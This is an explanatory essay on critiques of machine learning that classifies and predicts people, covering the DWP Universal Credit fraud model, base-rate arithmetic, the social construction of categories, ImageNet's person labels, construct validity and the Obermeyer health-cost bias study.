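# Critiques of machine learning that classifies people and predicts their behaviour

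## What it means to sort and predict people by machine

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer derives a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. When the examples are records about people, the system can sort people into categories or estimate things about them that nobody has checked. Courts receive scores for the risk that a defendant will miss a trial date, hospitals receive alerts about patients who may have sepsis, and universities receive lists of students who look likely to drop out. Such tools are common. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), over 60 per cent of Americans live in places that use risk scores in pretrial decisions.

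Critics from philosophy, social science and computer science object to much of this classification and prediction. Their main arguments are that the categories are open to dispute and that some of the harm would remain even if the systems made no mistakes. Readers need to know roughly how the systems work to judge these arguments. Classification means assigning a person to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "high risk" and "not high risk". Prediction, in machine learning, means estimating any unknown value, whether or not it lies in the future. Software that guesses a person's age from a photograph is making a prediction in this sense.

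### From a question to a flag

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) suspects that some Universal Credit claims are fraudulent, but it has too few staff to investigate every one. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, and the department paid 1.4 million of these in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. A model scores the requests before payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, outlines the model's design, though the department withholds much of the detail.

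The builders of such a system first choose what they want to know, which here is whether a request is fraudulent. Fraud is a construct, meaning something one wants to know about a person but cannot observe directly. It involves an intention to deceive, and databases do not record intentions.

So the builders need a target variable, a recorded quantity that the model will learn to predict in place of the construct. DWP discloses only that its target comes from "historic Advances outcome data". In its fairness assessment of July 2025, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department treats a referral as correct if an official went on to refuse the payment. But an official can refuse an honest applicant whose paperwork is muddled, and can pay a careful fraudster. The assessment therefore compares the model's referrals with human decisions about fraud, which may well be close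 to fraud itself but are not the same thing.

Data scientists often improvise when choosing the target a model will predict. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare and found that they made do with whatever data they had. Some swapped one target for another when the first proved too hard to predict.

Each past request becomes an example, a row holding a label (the value of the target variable) and a set of features (the other recorded facts the model may use). Training treats the label as the truth. DWP does not publish its model's features. The IMA, a British watchdog for the rights of EU citizens, looked into concerns about nationality and stated in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that classified material had satisfied it that nationality was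 not a risk factor in the model. By the department's own count, the model still referred non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate for UK nationals. Both findings can be true, because ordinary features can carry some of the same information as nationality.

The computer then fits the model. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) uses X for a person's features and Y for an outcome that is unknown when the decision is due. The computer uses past cases, where Y is known, to find a function f whose output, Ŷ = f(X), is as close to Y as it can get. The function may be a weighted sum of a few features or have millions of adjustable numbers. Either way, it captures how people with similar records tended to turn out, but doesn't explain why.

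For a benefit request, the model outputs a probability of fraud, and somebody has to pick the threshold above which the system flags the request. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, describes the DWP model as working this way. A lower threshold catches more fraud but delays more honest people. Data alone cannot determine where to set it, because the choice depends on how the office weighs missed fraud against those delays and on how many investigators it employs.

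In the last step, a DWP official reviews each flagged request and decides whether to pay. The official sees no score and does not learn that the model made the referral, and some randomly chosen control cases are mixed in with the flagged ones. For applicants who are flagged and then approved, the median wait for payment is one day longer. If officials' decisions later serve as labels for retraining the model, its earlier referrals will affect its new training data.

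### Labelling, forecasting and deciding

The fraud model labels something that is already true or false on the day of the request, and an investigator with enough time might find out which. A score for re-arrest or for dropping out of school forecasts an event that has not happened yet, so no investigation can settle it that day. AI Snake Oil's *A sneak peek into the book* makes this the main contrast between social forecasting and a task like transcribing speech. The phrase "high risk" obscures the difference because it can mean either "probably lying now" or "likely to offend later".

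An accurate prediction does not guarantee a good decision. Liu and colleagues distinguish prediction, decision and outcome, and cite mixed evidence on whether using predictions improves outcomes. At Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. An observational study of Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropouts suggested that it had little or no effect. In a large pilot with employment caseworkers, software recommended the programme likely to help each jobseeker most, but the caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations. A score affects people only when someone uses it, and the same dropout score could lead to one student getting a tutor and another losing a place.

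### An early map of the tasks

In a 2019 talk at MIT, *How to recognize AI snake oil*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divided applications of AI into three groups. The first, perception, included face recognition, speech to text and medical diagnosis from scans. He argued that progress in this group was rapid because the tasks have clear right answers, as when two photographs either show the same person or do not. The second, automating judgement, included spam filtering, essay grading and hate speech detection. Software for these tasks imitates human judgement, and some error will always remain because reasonable people disagree about the right answer. The third, predicting social outcomes, included predicting re-offending, job performance and which children are at risk. Narayanan called this group "fundamentally dubious", arguing that nobody can predict the future and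 that elaborate models had barely outperformed simple scoring rules.

Narayanan also called the scheme incomplete and crude, which is fair. It omits benefit fraud, which would not fit it well. Software that infers a person's gender from a photograph has no obvious place in it either, because such software takes the same input as face recognition, but the image contains no comparable fact to check the answer against. The scheme is also seven years old and predates the everyday use of chatbots and image generators. Narayanan said in an interview for *Princeton’s ‘AI Snake Oil’ author says the real fear isn’t thinking machines* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that the "snake oil" criticism largely does not extend to generative AI, but he remains sceptical of systems sold as able to make high-stakes predictions about individuals.

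*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a later textbook chapter, classifies systems by what the computer takes over. The computer may apply rules that people have already written, imitate people's past decisions, or find rules in data about outcomes. These categories can also be hard to tell apart. The chapter warns that when there is no objective record of the outcome, a system that seems to predict a fact may be imitating human judgement. The DWP model seems to be an example, since it was scored against officials' refusals.

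### What "80 per cent accurate" can mean

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 claims are fraudulent. That 5 per cent is the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait or outcome in question. Suppose also that a model correctly classifies 80 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 80 per cent of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest | 190 | 760 | 950 |
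| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, which is 40 plus 760 out of 1,000, or 80 per cent. Recall is the share of fraudulent claims that the model catches, which is 40 out of 50, also 80 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, which is only 40 out of 230, or about 17 per cent, so roughly five in every six people under investigation have done nothing wrong.

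Most of the model's flags are wrong because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones nineteen to one, not because it has malfunctioned. A 20 per cent error rate on the honest claims produces many more flags than an 80 per cent success rate on the fraudulent ones. If 500 of the 1,000 claims were fraudulent, the same model would flag 400 correctly and 100 wrongly, and its precision would be 80 per cent. A useless system can also have high accuracy. Software that never flagged anybody would be 95 per cent accurate on the original 1,000 claims and would catch no fraud.

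Picking claims at random would give a precision of 5 per cent, so the imaginary model is about three and a half times as precise as chance. DWP reports that its real model is 2.9 times as effective as a random sample. That is a real gain for an office with limited staff, but a claimant cannot work out from it how likely a flag is to be mistaken. Tripling a low base rate can still leave most flags wrong, and the department does not report the percentages behind the ratio.

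Precision can also differ between groups. The DWP model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate for those aged 35 to 44, but officials refused the older group's referred requests at 0.58 times the younger group's rate. The department concluded that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and promised to retrain it.

### Where the criticism came from

Much of the criticism predates the software. Guerdan and colleagues trace the study of data categories to the sociologists and historians of science Bruno Latour, Steve Woolgar and Geoffrey Bowker. Latour and Woolgar argued that laboratories produce facts through social as well as technical work, and Bowker examined how politics and the International Classification of Diseases shape each other. Disability scholarship contributed a distrust of the statistical norm and of treating any departure from it as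 a defect.

Scholars of gender had a more immediate complaint. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) brings together several of these scholars. Os Keyes warned in 2018 that institutions might use gender-recognition software to police bathrooms. Sasha Costanza-Chock wrote about airport security searches from the position of a trans woman. Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues showed that facial analysis systems in practice reduce gender to how a person looks.

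Within computer science, the criticism grew out of fairness research, much of which compares how systems treat different groups. Some researchers came to think that the field was neglecting the prior question of whether an institution should use a given system at all. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) approached this question through validity, a social science concept concerning whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) took a harder line on systems that make decisions about individuals by predicting their futures. They argue that such a system should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer can justify how it avoids a set of recurring flaws.

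Abeba Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (University College Dublin, 2021), is the broadest statement of the critique. Drawing on complexity science, cognitive science and Black feminist thought, Birhane objects to AI tools "sorting, taxonomizing and predicting" human behaviour. She also claims that people are unpredictable in principle, which most of the other critics neither claim nor need for their arguments.

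### The argument in outline

No single author states the case in quite this form, but assembled from these sources it runs as follows.

1. People choose the categories. "Fraudulent", "employable" and "female" have boundaries that somebody drew for some purpose, and that others might draw elsewhere.
2. The data measure those categories through stand-ins: a refused payment for fraud, health spending for sickness, an arrest for a crime.
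3. Individual lives are only partly predictable, which puts a ceiling on how well any forecast about a particular person can do.
4. Predictions alter outcomes. If a forecast of crime sends more police to a district, they may record more crime there.
5. Some labels wrong people even when they are correct.
6. Therefore accuracy alone cannot justify the use of such a system.

Each of these premises is disputed. A chosen category need not be arbitrary, and every benefits agency has to distinguish honest claims from fraudulent ones in some way. Some stand-ins are very good, such as court records of whether a defendant turned up. Partial predictability may be enough if the alternative is worse, and DWP previously made every claimant attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. Predictions are also sometimes meant to alter outcomes. A dropout warning that gets a student a tutor has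 worked if the student then stays, even though this makes the forecast false.

Supporters of the premise about correct labels also qualify it. Dong and Wang hold that all gender prediction is to some degree illegitimate because it restricts people's capacity to determine their own gender. But they also hold that software guesses, combined across many people, can validly measure discrimination against women. They would permit that use where no other reasonable means exists and the researchers keep the harm as small as they can.

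One of these premises can also be false while the others are true. The premise about predictability explains why accuracy may be low but, unlike the others, gives no reason to think that high accuracy would be insufficient. A perfect forecast of re-arrest would refute it for that case, but would not answer the objection that arrests are a poor record of crime. With face recognition, by contrast, Narayanan expected accuracy to keep increasing and gave that as the reason to worry about the technology.

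The conclusion rules out only one justification, accuracy alone, and does not by itself forbid any system. Besides accuracy, DWP cites human review of every flag, the short delay and the burden of checking everybody, and on that basis judges the model "reasonable and proportionate". Wang and colleagues would agree that a developer must give reasons of this kind when a system forecasts people's futures, but they reject the presumption that the system may run until someone else proves it harmful.

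## Where the categories come from

A category is contestable when people can agree on every fact about someone and still reasonably disagree about whether that person belongs in it. Chemical elements are not contestable in this way, because any atom with 79 protons is gold, and a jeweller can test the metal in a ring.

The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. A family that has fled a famine falls outside this definition. Critics can agree with the drafters about the family's situation and still object to the drafters' definition. Similarly, "disabled" can mean having a medical impairment, being unable to work, or meeting obstacles that other people do not meet. One police force might list as gang members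 only those who admit to it, while another adds anyone whom officers often see with people already on the list.

This problem differs from uncertainty because more evidence can settle whether a claimant lied on a form, but not whether famine ought to make someone a refugee.

### Made by people, and real

Refugees, gang members and disabled people are social kinds, meaning kinds that exist in the social world and depend in some way on what people do. Such kinds can still be real. Money is a convention, for example, but tenants still have to pay rent. In an interview with MIT News, the philosopher Sally Haslanger gave being married and being rich as examples of social differences that are "very real".

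*Tracing the Sociopolitical Reality of Race* (Haslanger, 2019) argues that social kinds depend on people in different ways. Legislatures create sheriffs by statute, so anyone who knows the statute knows what a sheriff is. Nobody planned the "urban pioneer", the artist or single renter who moves to a poor neighbourhood for the low rent, attracts cafés and so gives landlords a reason to charge more. Social scientists had to discover that kind by studying cities, much as chemists discover chemical kinds, and their explanation would still hold if the kind had another name. People who ask what justice or personhood is are trying to understand a practice that they take part in and may decide to change. Many categories that institutions use mix these cases. No statute defines "employable", and an employer who defines it is partly describing workers and partly deciding what to value in them.

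A philosopher can accept that people construct a category without denying that it is real, a position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction*. How much a category's members have in common is a separate question, as *Social Categories are Natural Kinds, Not Objective Types* makes clear. Being on a gang list has real effects on how the police treat somebody, even if the list includes both a drug dealer and a cousin who once gave him a lift. But a model can forecast violence from the list only if the people on it are alike in some way that is relevant to violence.

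### People who change when classified

People often know what others call them and respond to it, whereas calling a metal gold does nothing to the metal. The philosopher Ian Hacking built much of his work on this difference. In *Making Up People*, an essay for the London Review of Books, he illustrates it with multiple personality.

Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality, which resembled cases that doctors had discussed a century earlier and largely forgotten. Unhappy people started to show the symptoms their therapists expected. Early patients had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, which became part of the standard description, and therapists tried to draw out more. Psychiatrists settled on early sexual abuse as the cause, and patients then recovered memories of it. Television talk shows spread the idea. Hacking wrote in 1986 that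 there could never be "split" bars, for people with multiple personalities, in the way that there were gay bars, but he visited one in 1991. Psychiatrists later renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder and stopped expecting patients to have several separate personalities, and patients stopped showing them.

Hacking described a looping effect, in which classifying people changes them and the change then leads experts to revise the classification. In his account, the loop involves institutions, such as clinics and weekend training courses, and the experts who work in them and decide what counts as knowledge about the condition.

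Hacking claimed that nobody in 1955 lived as a multiple personality, in the sense of understanding themselves and dealing with family and employers in that way. This doesn't require the condition to be fake, so believers and sceptics can both accept it, even if they disagree about whether multiple personalities existed then. He made the same claim about high-functioning autism in 1950, though he thought such people plainly did exist at the time.

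In earlier work Hacking had gone further and argued that kinds of people cannot be natural kinds, like gold or tigers, because only people react to ideas about themselves. Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, replies that classification changes plants and animals too. People grow marijuana in attics and wardrobes because it is illegal, which alters how the plants look, and breeders have reshaped sheep and pigs by mating prize-winners. Cooper accepts that only people respond to ideas, but points out that only bacteria respond to antibiotics, and nobody concludes from this that bacteria are not a natural kind. Ideas can also cause objective changes, as when a woman loses weight after seeing pictures of an ideal figure. Cooper notes that Hacking had by then changed his position and was considering whether autism might be both a human kind and a natural kind.

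Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, disputes a different step. People often react to a diagnosis, but experts need to revise the diagnostic category only if many patients change in the same way and the change affects what defines the condition. A depression diagnosis may change how someone feels and acts without affecting the criteria for depression. Down syndrome is still defined by an extra twenty-first chromosome, however people feel about the name. In Tsou's view, looping happens, but less often than Hacking implied, and researchers have to look for it case by case.

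Feedback can also keep a category stable, which is why Laimann (2020), in *Capricious Kinds*, thinks the debate has focused too much on instability. Haslanger gave an example in the MIT News interview. If people believe a child cannot learn and so deny her an education, she may end up unable to learn certain things, and the original judgement will look correct.

A model trained on old labels can go wrong whether the category has drifted or feedback has kept it stable. In the first case, the model keeps applying a meaning that people have given up. In the second, it finds a reliable pattern that the category itself helped to produce. Lu, Kay and McKee (2022), in *Subverting machines, fluctuating identities*, argue that machine learning usually represents identity as discrete, fixed and backed by a true answer, and therefore freezes existing categories. Their claim is too general. Labels for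 Down syndrome will not become outdated the way labels for a social identity might, and developers can retrain a model on newer labels, though somebody first has to notice that the category needs attention.

### How classifications drop out of sight

In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) argue that classifications are "ordinarily invisible" as long as they work. As an experiment, they suggest ignoring one's gender and using the nearest toilet, which makes a category that nobody was thinking about obvious at once. Looking for a library book shelved under the wrong number has a similar effect.

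An ideal classification system would follow consistent principles, give every item exactly one place and leave nothing out. Bowker and Star looked at many working systems and found none that met this standard. Their main example is the International Classification of Diseases, which governments use to record what people die of. Such records have always contained judgements. In 1650 British officials attributed 696 deaths to being "aged" and 9 to grief. By 1930 the international rules counted an adult's starvation as a misfortune and a child's as homicide. There may be good reasons for that rule, but anyone who later counts homicides from the records is relying on it, probably without knowing.

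People who apply a classification may doubt it themselves. Bowker and Star cite the anthropologist Allan Young, who observed that psychiatrists increasingly use the language of the American diagnostic manual with one another and with their accounting departments, though they often doubt its categories. A computer that learns from the psychiatrists' records has no access to these doubts.

Bowker and Star argue that every category favours some point of view and silences another. They consider this unavoidable and "not bad, but dangerous", partly because people can forget that someone chose the categories. They do not conclude that people should stop classifying.

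### Why accuracy cannot vindicate a category

These points support an argument about what an accuracy figure can establish.

1. Somebody picked the category's boundary from among several defensible ones.
2. The choice affects what people receive, such as a benefit, a visa or a visit from the police.
3. Testing, like training, treats the resulting labels as the truth, because developers usually test a model on examples that they have set aside from the same data.
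4. Measured accuracy is therefore agreement with the choice, and it cannot show that the choice was right.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a disability benefit. Of these, 100 cannot work at all, and another 100 can work a little but need help to wash and dress. The benefits office classes only the first group as disabled. A model that reproduces the office's decisions exactly is 100 per cent accurate. If the office then relabels the data to include people who need help to wash and dress, the same model's accuracy drops to 90 per cent, and it misses half of the disabled applicants. Neither accuracy figure shows who ought to get the benefit.

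Defenders of a category can sometimes point to evidence that does not come from its own labels. Phenylketonuria, one of Tsou's examples, is an inherited disorder in which the body lacks an enzyme. Doctors who diagnose it in a baby can predict that a special diet will help. The success of that prediction supports the category, because the baby's health is a separate fact from the diagnosis. But predictive success of this kind supports a category only for some uses. Racial classification under apartheid would have predicted a South African's income very well, since the state allotted work and land by race, yet this did not justify the classification.

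The age of legal adulthood fits all the premises, but hardly anyone objects to it. Legislators could defend 17 or 19 about as well as 18. The line determines who may vote or sign a contract, and software trained to separate adults from minors would learn where legislators had put it. The rule is public, it applies to everyone alike, and nearly everyone eventually reaches the required age. A birth certificate shows which side of the line a person is on. Legislators can also move the line, as Japan's did when they lowered it from 20 to 18, effective 2022. The argument still holds, because the software's accuracy doesn't justify the line, but a boundary that people chose can be fair, and its authority comes from how they chose it and how they apply it.

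Race is much harder, because it has no equivalent of the birth certificate. Haslanger describes race as a social position that people occupy because of how others interpret their bodies. She told MIT News that she is white in the United States because people assume from her appearance that her ancestors came from Europe. A person's appearance can differ from what others would expect given their ancestry, and how they describe themselves may match neither.

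A woman with one Black grandparent may call herself Black while strangers take her for white. A researcher studying whether landlords turn away Black applicants at the door needs to record how landlords see her, while a census office that wants to know which communities people belong to needs her own answer. A model trained on one set of labels would be wrong about her by the other, and no further fact would make either label correct for every purpose. Haslanger similarly thinks the question "What is race?" has different answers depending on who is asking and why. Philosophers who deny that races exist would still need some way to record what the landlords did.

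The list of available races is also a choice. Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, and the artist Trevor Paglen discuss several such lists in *Excavating AI*, their 2019 essay on training images. UTKFace, a collection of over 20,000 face photographs, sorts people into White, Black, Asian, Indian and "Others". South Africa's apartheid government used four categories and assigned people to them by "appearance and general acceptance or repute". Officials reclassified many people, some more than once. Many white South Africans would have been classified as Black under the American "one-drop" rule, which counted anyone with a single African ancestor as Black.

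In the 1990s Americans argued over whether the census should let people tick more than one race. Multiracial people and their families marched on Washington in favour. The Congressional Black Caucus and several civil rights groups opposed the change because they feared it would weaken their communities' political voice. The government adopted the option in 1997, and millions used it in the 2000 census. Measuring accuracy could not have resolved the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what the count was for.

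### ImageNet's people

ImageNet, the best-known collection of training images of the 2010s, took its categories from WordNet, a database of English that researchers at Princeton began in the 1980s. Nobody had picked these categories with photographs in mind. WordNet groups synonyms into concepts and nests the concepts, so that "chair" comes under "seat" and "seat" under "furniture". ImageNet's builders took WordNet's nouns, collected pictures for each from the web, and hired online workers, who sorted an average of 50 images a minute. The builders presented the project in 2009, and it grew to over 14 million images in 21,841 categories. A Toronto team's victory in the annual ImageNet contest in 2012 helped start the continuing boom in neural networks.

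Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), who included members of the ImageNet team, counted 2,832 categories of person in ImageNet, containing about 8.3 per cent of its images. The contest used only three of them: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Few researchers looked closely at the rest until Crawford and Paglen did. They found a woman on a beach towel under "kleptomaniac" and a child in sunglasses under "failure, loser". Other categories included "debtor", "snob", and separate ones for assistant and associate professors. WordNet rightly has an entry for "debtor", since it is an English word, but it was a mistake to suppose that a photograph could show that someone is in debt.

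Crawford and Paglen also trained a model on the person categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where anyone could upload a photograph and see the label it received. The ImageNet team had already discarded some offensive terms while building the collection and had disabled downloads of the full data in January 2019, according to a statement by ImageNet. The Art Newspaper (2019) reported that in September the team announced the removal of 438 "unsafe" categories, meaning those offensive in any context, and 1,155 "sensitive" ones that could offend in some contexts. This also removed about 600,000 images. *ImageNet Gets a Makeover* reports that the researchers then rated the remaining words by how easy they were to picture and dropped the nearly 90 per cent that scored low.

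| Stage | Person categories removed | Person categories left |
|---|---|---|
| Original collection | – | 2,832 |
| "Unsafe" | 438 | 2,394 |
| "Sensitive" | 1,155 | 1,239 |
| Hard to picture | 1,081 | 158 |

When ImageNet (2021) relaunched its website, it again offered the full dataset for download, now without the 2,674 discarded categories.

Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Image Datasets*, examined a second collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, which MIT researchers had assembled automatically from WordNet's nouns. They used the term "WordNet effect" for the way image collections inherit faults from their source of words. Gizmodo reported that they had found over 1,750 images with offensive labels. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, Prabhu and Birhane had suggested that the creators review the labels for people, as ImageNet's creators had done.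 The creators instead apologised, withdrew the collection permanently and asked other researchers to delete their copies. They explained that the images were too small, at 32 by 32 pixels, and too numerous to check by hand.

Crawford and Paglen argue that removing slurs does not solve the problem, because there is no neutral standpoint from which to label people. This is persuasive about "debtor" but much less so about "scuba diver", since a photograph usually shows whether someone is scuba diving. They also describe a scale from descriptive nouns to judgemental ones, and the test of how easily people can picture a word partly separates the two. Their practical worry is harder to answer. Laboratories all over the world had already downloaded these collections, and once the originals disappear, outsiders have more trouble tracing what a model learned from them.

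Today's image-and-text models mostly learn about people from pictures paired with text from the web, so their words for people come from captions and other accompanying text. These models have no fixed list of categories. Users supply their own when they ask which of several descriptions best fits a photograph, and someone who offers only "honest" and "dishonest" may well get one of them back unless the developers have trained the model to decline. Because caption writers, developers and users now all shape the categories, the choice is harder to inspect than a list of 2,832 nouns. Birhane, Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe examined such data in a 2021 paper, *Multimodal datasets: misogyny, pornography, and malignant stereotypes*.

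### The cost of going uncounted

An obvious objection is that science and government cannot do without categories. Doctors need diagnoses, and no state can pay a disability benefit without deciding who is disabled. Many of the critics agree. D'Ignazio and Klein, in *Why we need to rethink the way we classify people*, consider classifying nobody but reject the idea, because a computer can process information only after someone has put it into categories. Hacking, too, made a point of praising bureaucracies that identify young children with developmental problems and give them extra help, even though the officials' criteria come to shape what "autistic" means.

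Not being counted can also harm people. American officials use census figures to draw voting districts and distribute billions of dollars in federal money. A Republican-led proposal would have added a citizenship question to the 2020 census. Undocumented immigrants who feared deportation would have been less likely to return the form, and the places where they live would then have lost money and political influence, which would have hurt their documented neighbours too. D'Ignazio and Klein use the term "paradox of exposure" for situations like this, in which the people who stand to gain most from being counted are also the most endangered by it.

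Institutions can reduce the danger by keeping counts apart from decisions about individuals. People face far less risk from a census office that publishes only totals and is legally barred from sharing a household's answers with immigration officers than from a list of names with a category beside each one. Dong and Wang's exception for studies of discrimination rests on a similar distinction. A fraud model cannot offer this protection because its purpose is to pick out particular claimants.

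People have sometimes managed to change the categories they were placed in. Bowker and Star recount that the American Psychiatric Association stopped listing homosexuality as an illness in its diagnostic manual after gay and lesbian advocates lobbied it. The advocates could read the definition and knew who published it. When a model flags someone's benefit request, that person may not know that the model exists, let alone which past decisions it was trained on.

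## From a concept to a label in the data

People can agree about a category and still measure it badly. Nearly everyone would agree that someone with heart failure and diabetes needs more medical care than someone with a sprained wrist. But a hospital that wants software to rank its patients by need must pick a number to stand for need, using databases that hold bills, appointments and test results.

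Social scientists call this step operationalisation. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many of the harms researchers attribute to biased software arise from a mismatch between the construct and the target variable. They begin with height, because even measuring height involves assumptions. Someone who measures a person with a ruler gets a slightly different reading each time, but the average of many readings approaches the true height. On dating websites, both men and women exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so even the average of a million profiles would overstate men's height. Collecting more labels does not correct errors that are consistently in one direction.

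The data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed started from records that already existed, whereas in textbook measurement a researcher who wants to know how good pupils are at mathematics designs a test and then collects the scores. The data scientists wanted a target that was valid, simple, usable elsewhere and easy for a model to predict, and that took few resources to obtain. These aims can conflict. For example, insurers record costs carefully, which makes cost an attractive target whether or not it measures need. Some interviewees combined several outcomes into one target to get closer to what they wanted, and some projects ended because no available target was good enough.

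Wang and colleagues list the constructs and targets of eight deployed systems. Navigate, which the company EAB makes for colleges, predicts which students will drop out, but colleges may measure this differently. One may check whether students are still enrolled the next autumn, another whether they graduate within four years, and another whether they ever graduate. A student who takes a year off to look after a parent and then finishes would miss the four-year target but meet the open-ended one. The target for Facebook's suicide-risk system was whether somebody had assessed the user as at high risk, which is an opinion about the user's state of mind.

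### Checking a measure against its construct

Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the construct people say it captures. It differs from reliability, which is whether the same thing gets the same measurement each time. Human Rights Watch found a failure of reliability in Universal Credit, whose computer system added up a claimant's wages over a month that started from the date of their claim. A worker paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in a month and so lose benefit, while a colleague with the same pay but a different claim date would not. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers could have caught this by varying the start date and checking whether the answer changed.

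Validity takes more work to check. Jacobs and Wallach bring together tests from political science, education and psychology, of which these five do most of the work:

| Test | What it checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else | Income alone understates the social position of an artist with large savings and low earnings |
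| Convergent | Whether it agrees with other sound measures of the same construct | Software gives a teacher a low score although her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents praise her |
| Discriminant | Whether it is picking up some other construct | A measure of social position matches gender perfectly |
| Predictive | Whether it helps to predict other things that go with the construct | Measurements of people's height bear no relation to their weight |
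| Consequential | What happens when people act on it | A kitchen fitter goes by standing height and puts the worktop out of a wheelchair user's reach |

Jacobs and Wallach add two looser checks, on whether the results look plausible and whether they support interesting hypotheses about the construct. They treat validity as a matter of degree, and as something people have to argue for. A measure can pass a test for a bad reason. Two scores trained on arrests will probably agree, which looks like convergent validity, although both miss every crime that led to no arrest. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) extends the scheme beyond data about people, to the use of language models as judges.

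Predictive validity is easy to confuse with accuracy. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a model's error on examples held back from training is a fair estimate of its error on new cases from the same population, provided the examples are numerous, independent of the model and drawn at random from that population. This estimate covers only how well the model predicts the label. Any larger conclusion needs a further assumption, and Freiesleben and Zezulka want researchers to state it and look for evidence for and against it. For example, a hospital can conclude that a model that predicts cost well also finds the neediest patients only if it assumes that costlier patients are needier. Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt an account in which validity is a property of the conclusion drawn from a score, not of the score itself. A cost score could therefore be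 valid for planning next year's budget but not for choosing whom to help.

### When cost stands in for illness

Suppose two groups of patients are equally ill, but hospitals spend $10,000 a year on each member of the first group and $7,000 on each member of the second, perhaps because the second group lives further from a clinic or cannot get time off work. If predicted cost is used to measure need, a model that predicts cost perfectly will rank everyone in the first group as needier. A care programme that admits patients with a predicted cost above $8,500 will admit all of the first group and none of the second. If spending rises in proportion to illness within each group, someone in the second group must be about 43 per cent sicker to get the same score (10,000 / 7,000 ≈ 1.43).

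A better algorithm can't help, because the model already predicts cost perfectly. Deleting the column that records group membership can't help either, as long as the model still does so from the other columns.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this pattern in software that American health systems used for millions of patients. The software helped choose people for "high-risk care management", which gives patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. It used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict their total medical costs for the following year.

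Outsiders rarely see a commercial system's inputs, its scores and what later happened to the people it scored. Obermeyer and colleagues had all three for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

Black and White patients to whom the software gave the same score went on to have almost the same costs. At the median score, these were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, costs were $1,801 a year lower for Black patients. Everybody in the study had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, child care, jobs and distrust of doctors may contribute to it, and cite a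 trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. As a result, at the score where the hospital put patients forward automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Their diabetes, blood pressure and anaemia were also worse.

The study's best-known figure is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. It comes from a simulation in which the researchers swapped healthier White patients above the selection cutoff for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. They used illness recorded during the year the software was forecasting, which no real model has in advance. In a second experiment, which gives a better idea of what a developer could achieve, the researchers trained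 three new models on the same kind of data and changed only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3 per cent.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

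All three targets are defensible, and the models differ only moderately in how much cost or illness they find. But the choice of target can nearly double the Black share of the group.

Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions but corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme. They would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

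The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the company tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to build on this in a later version.

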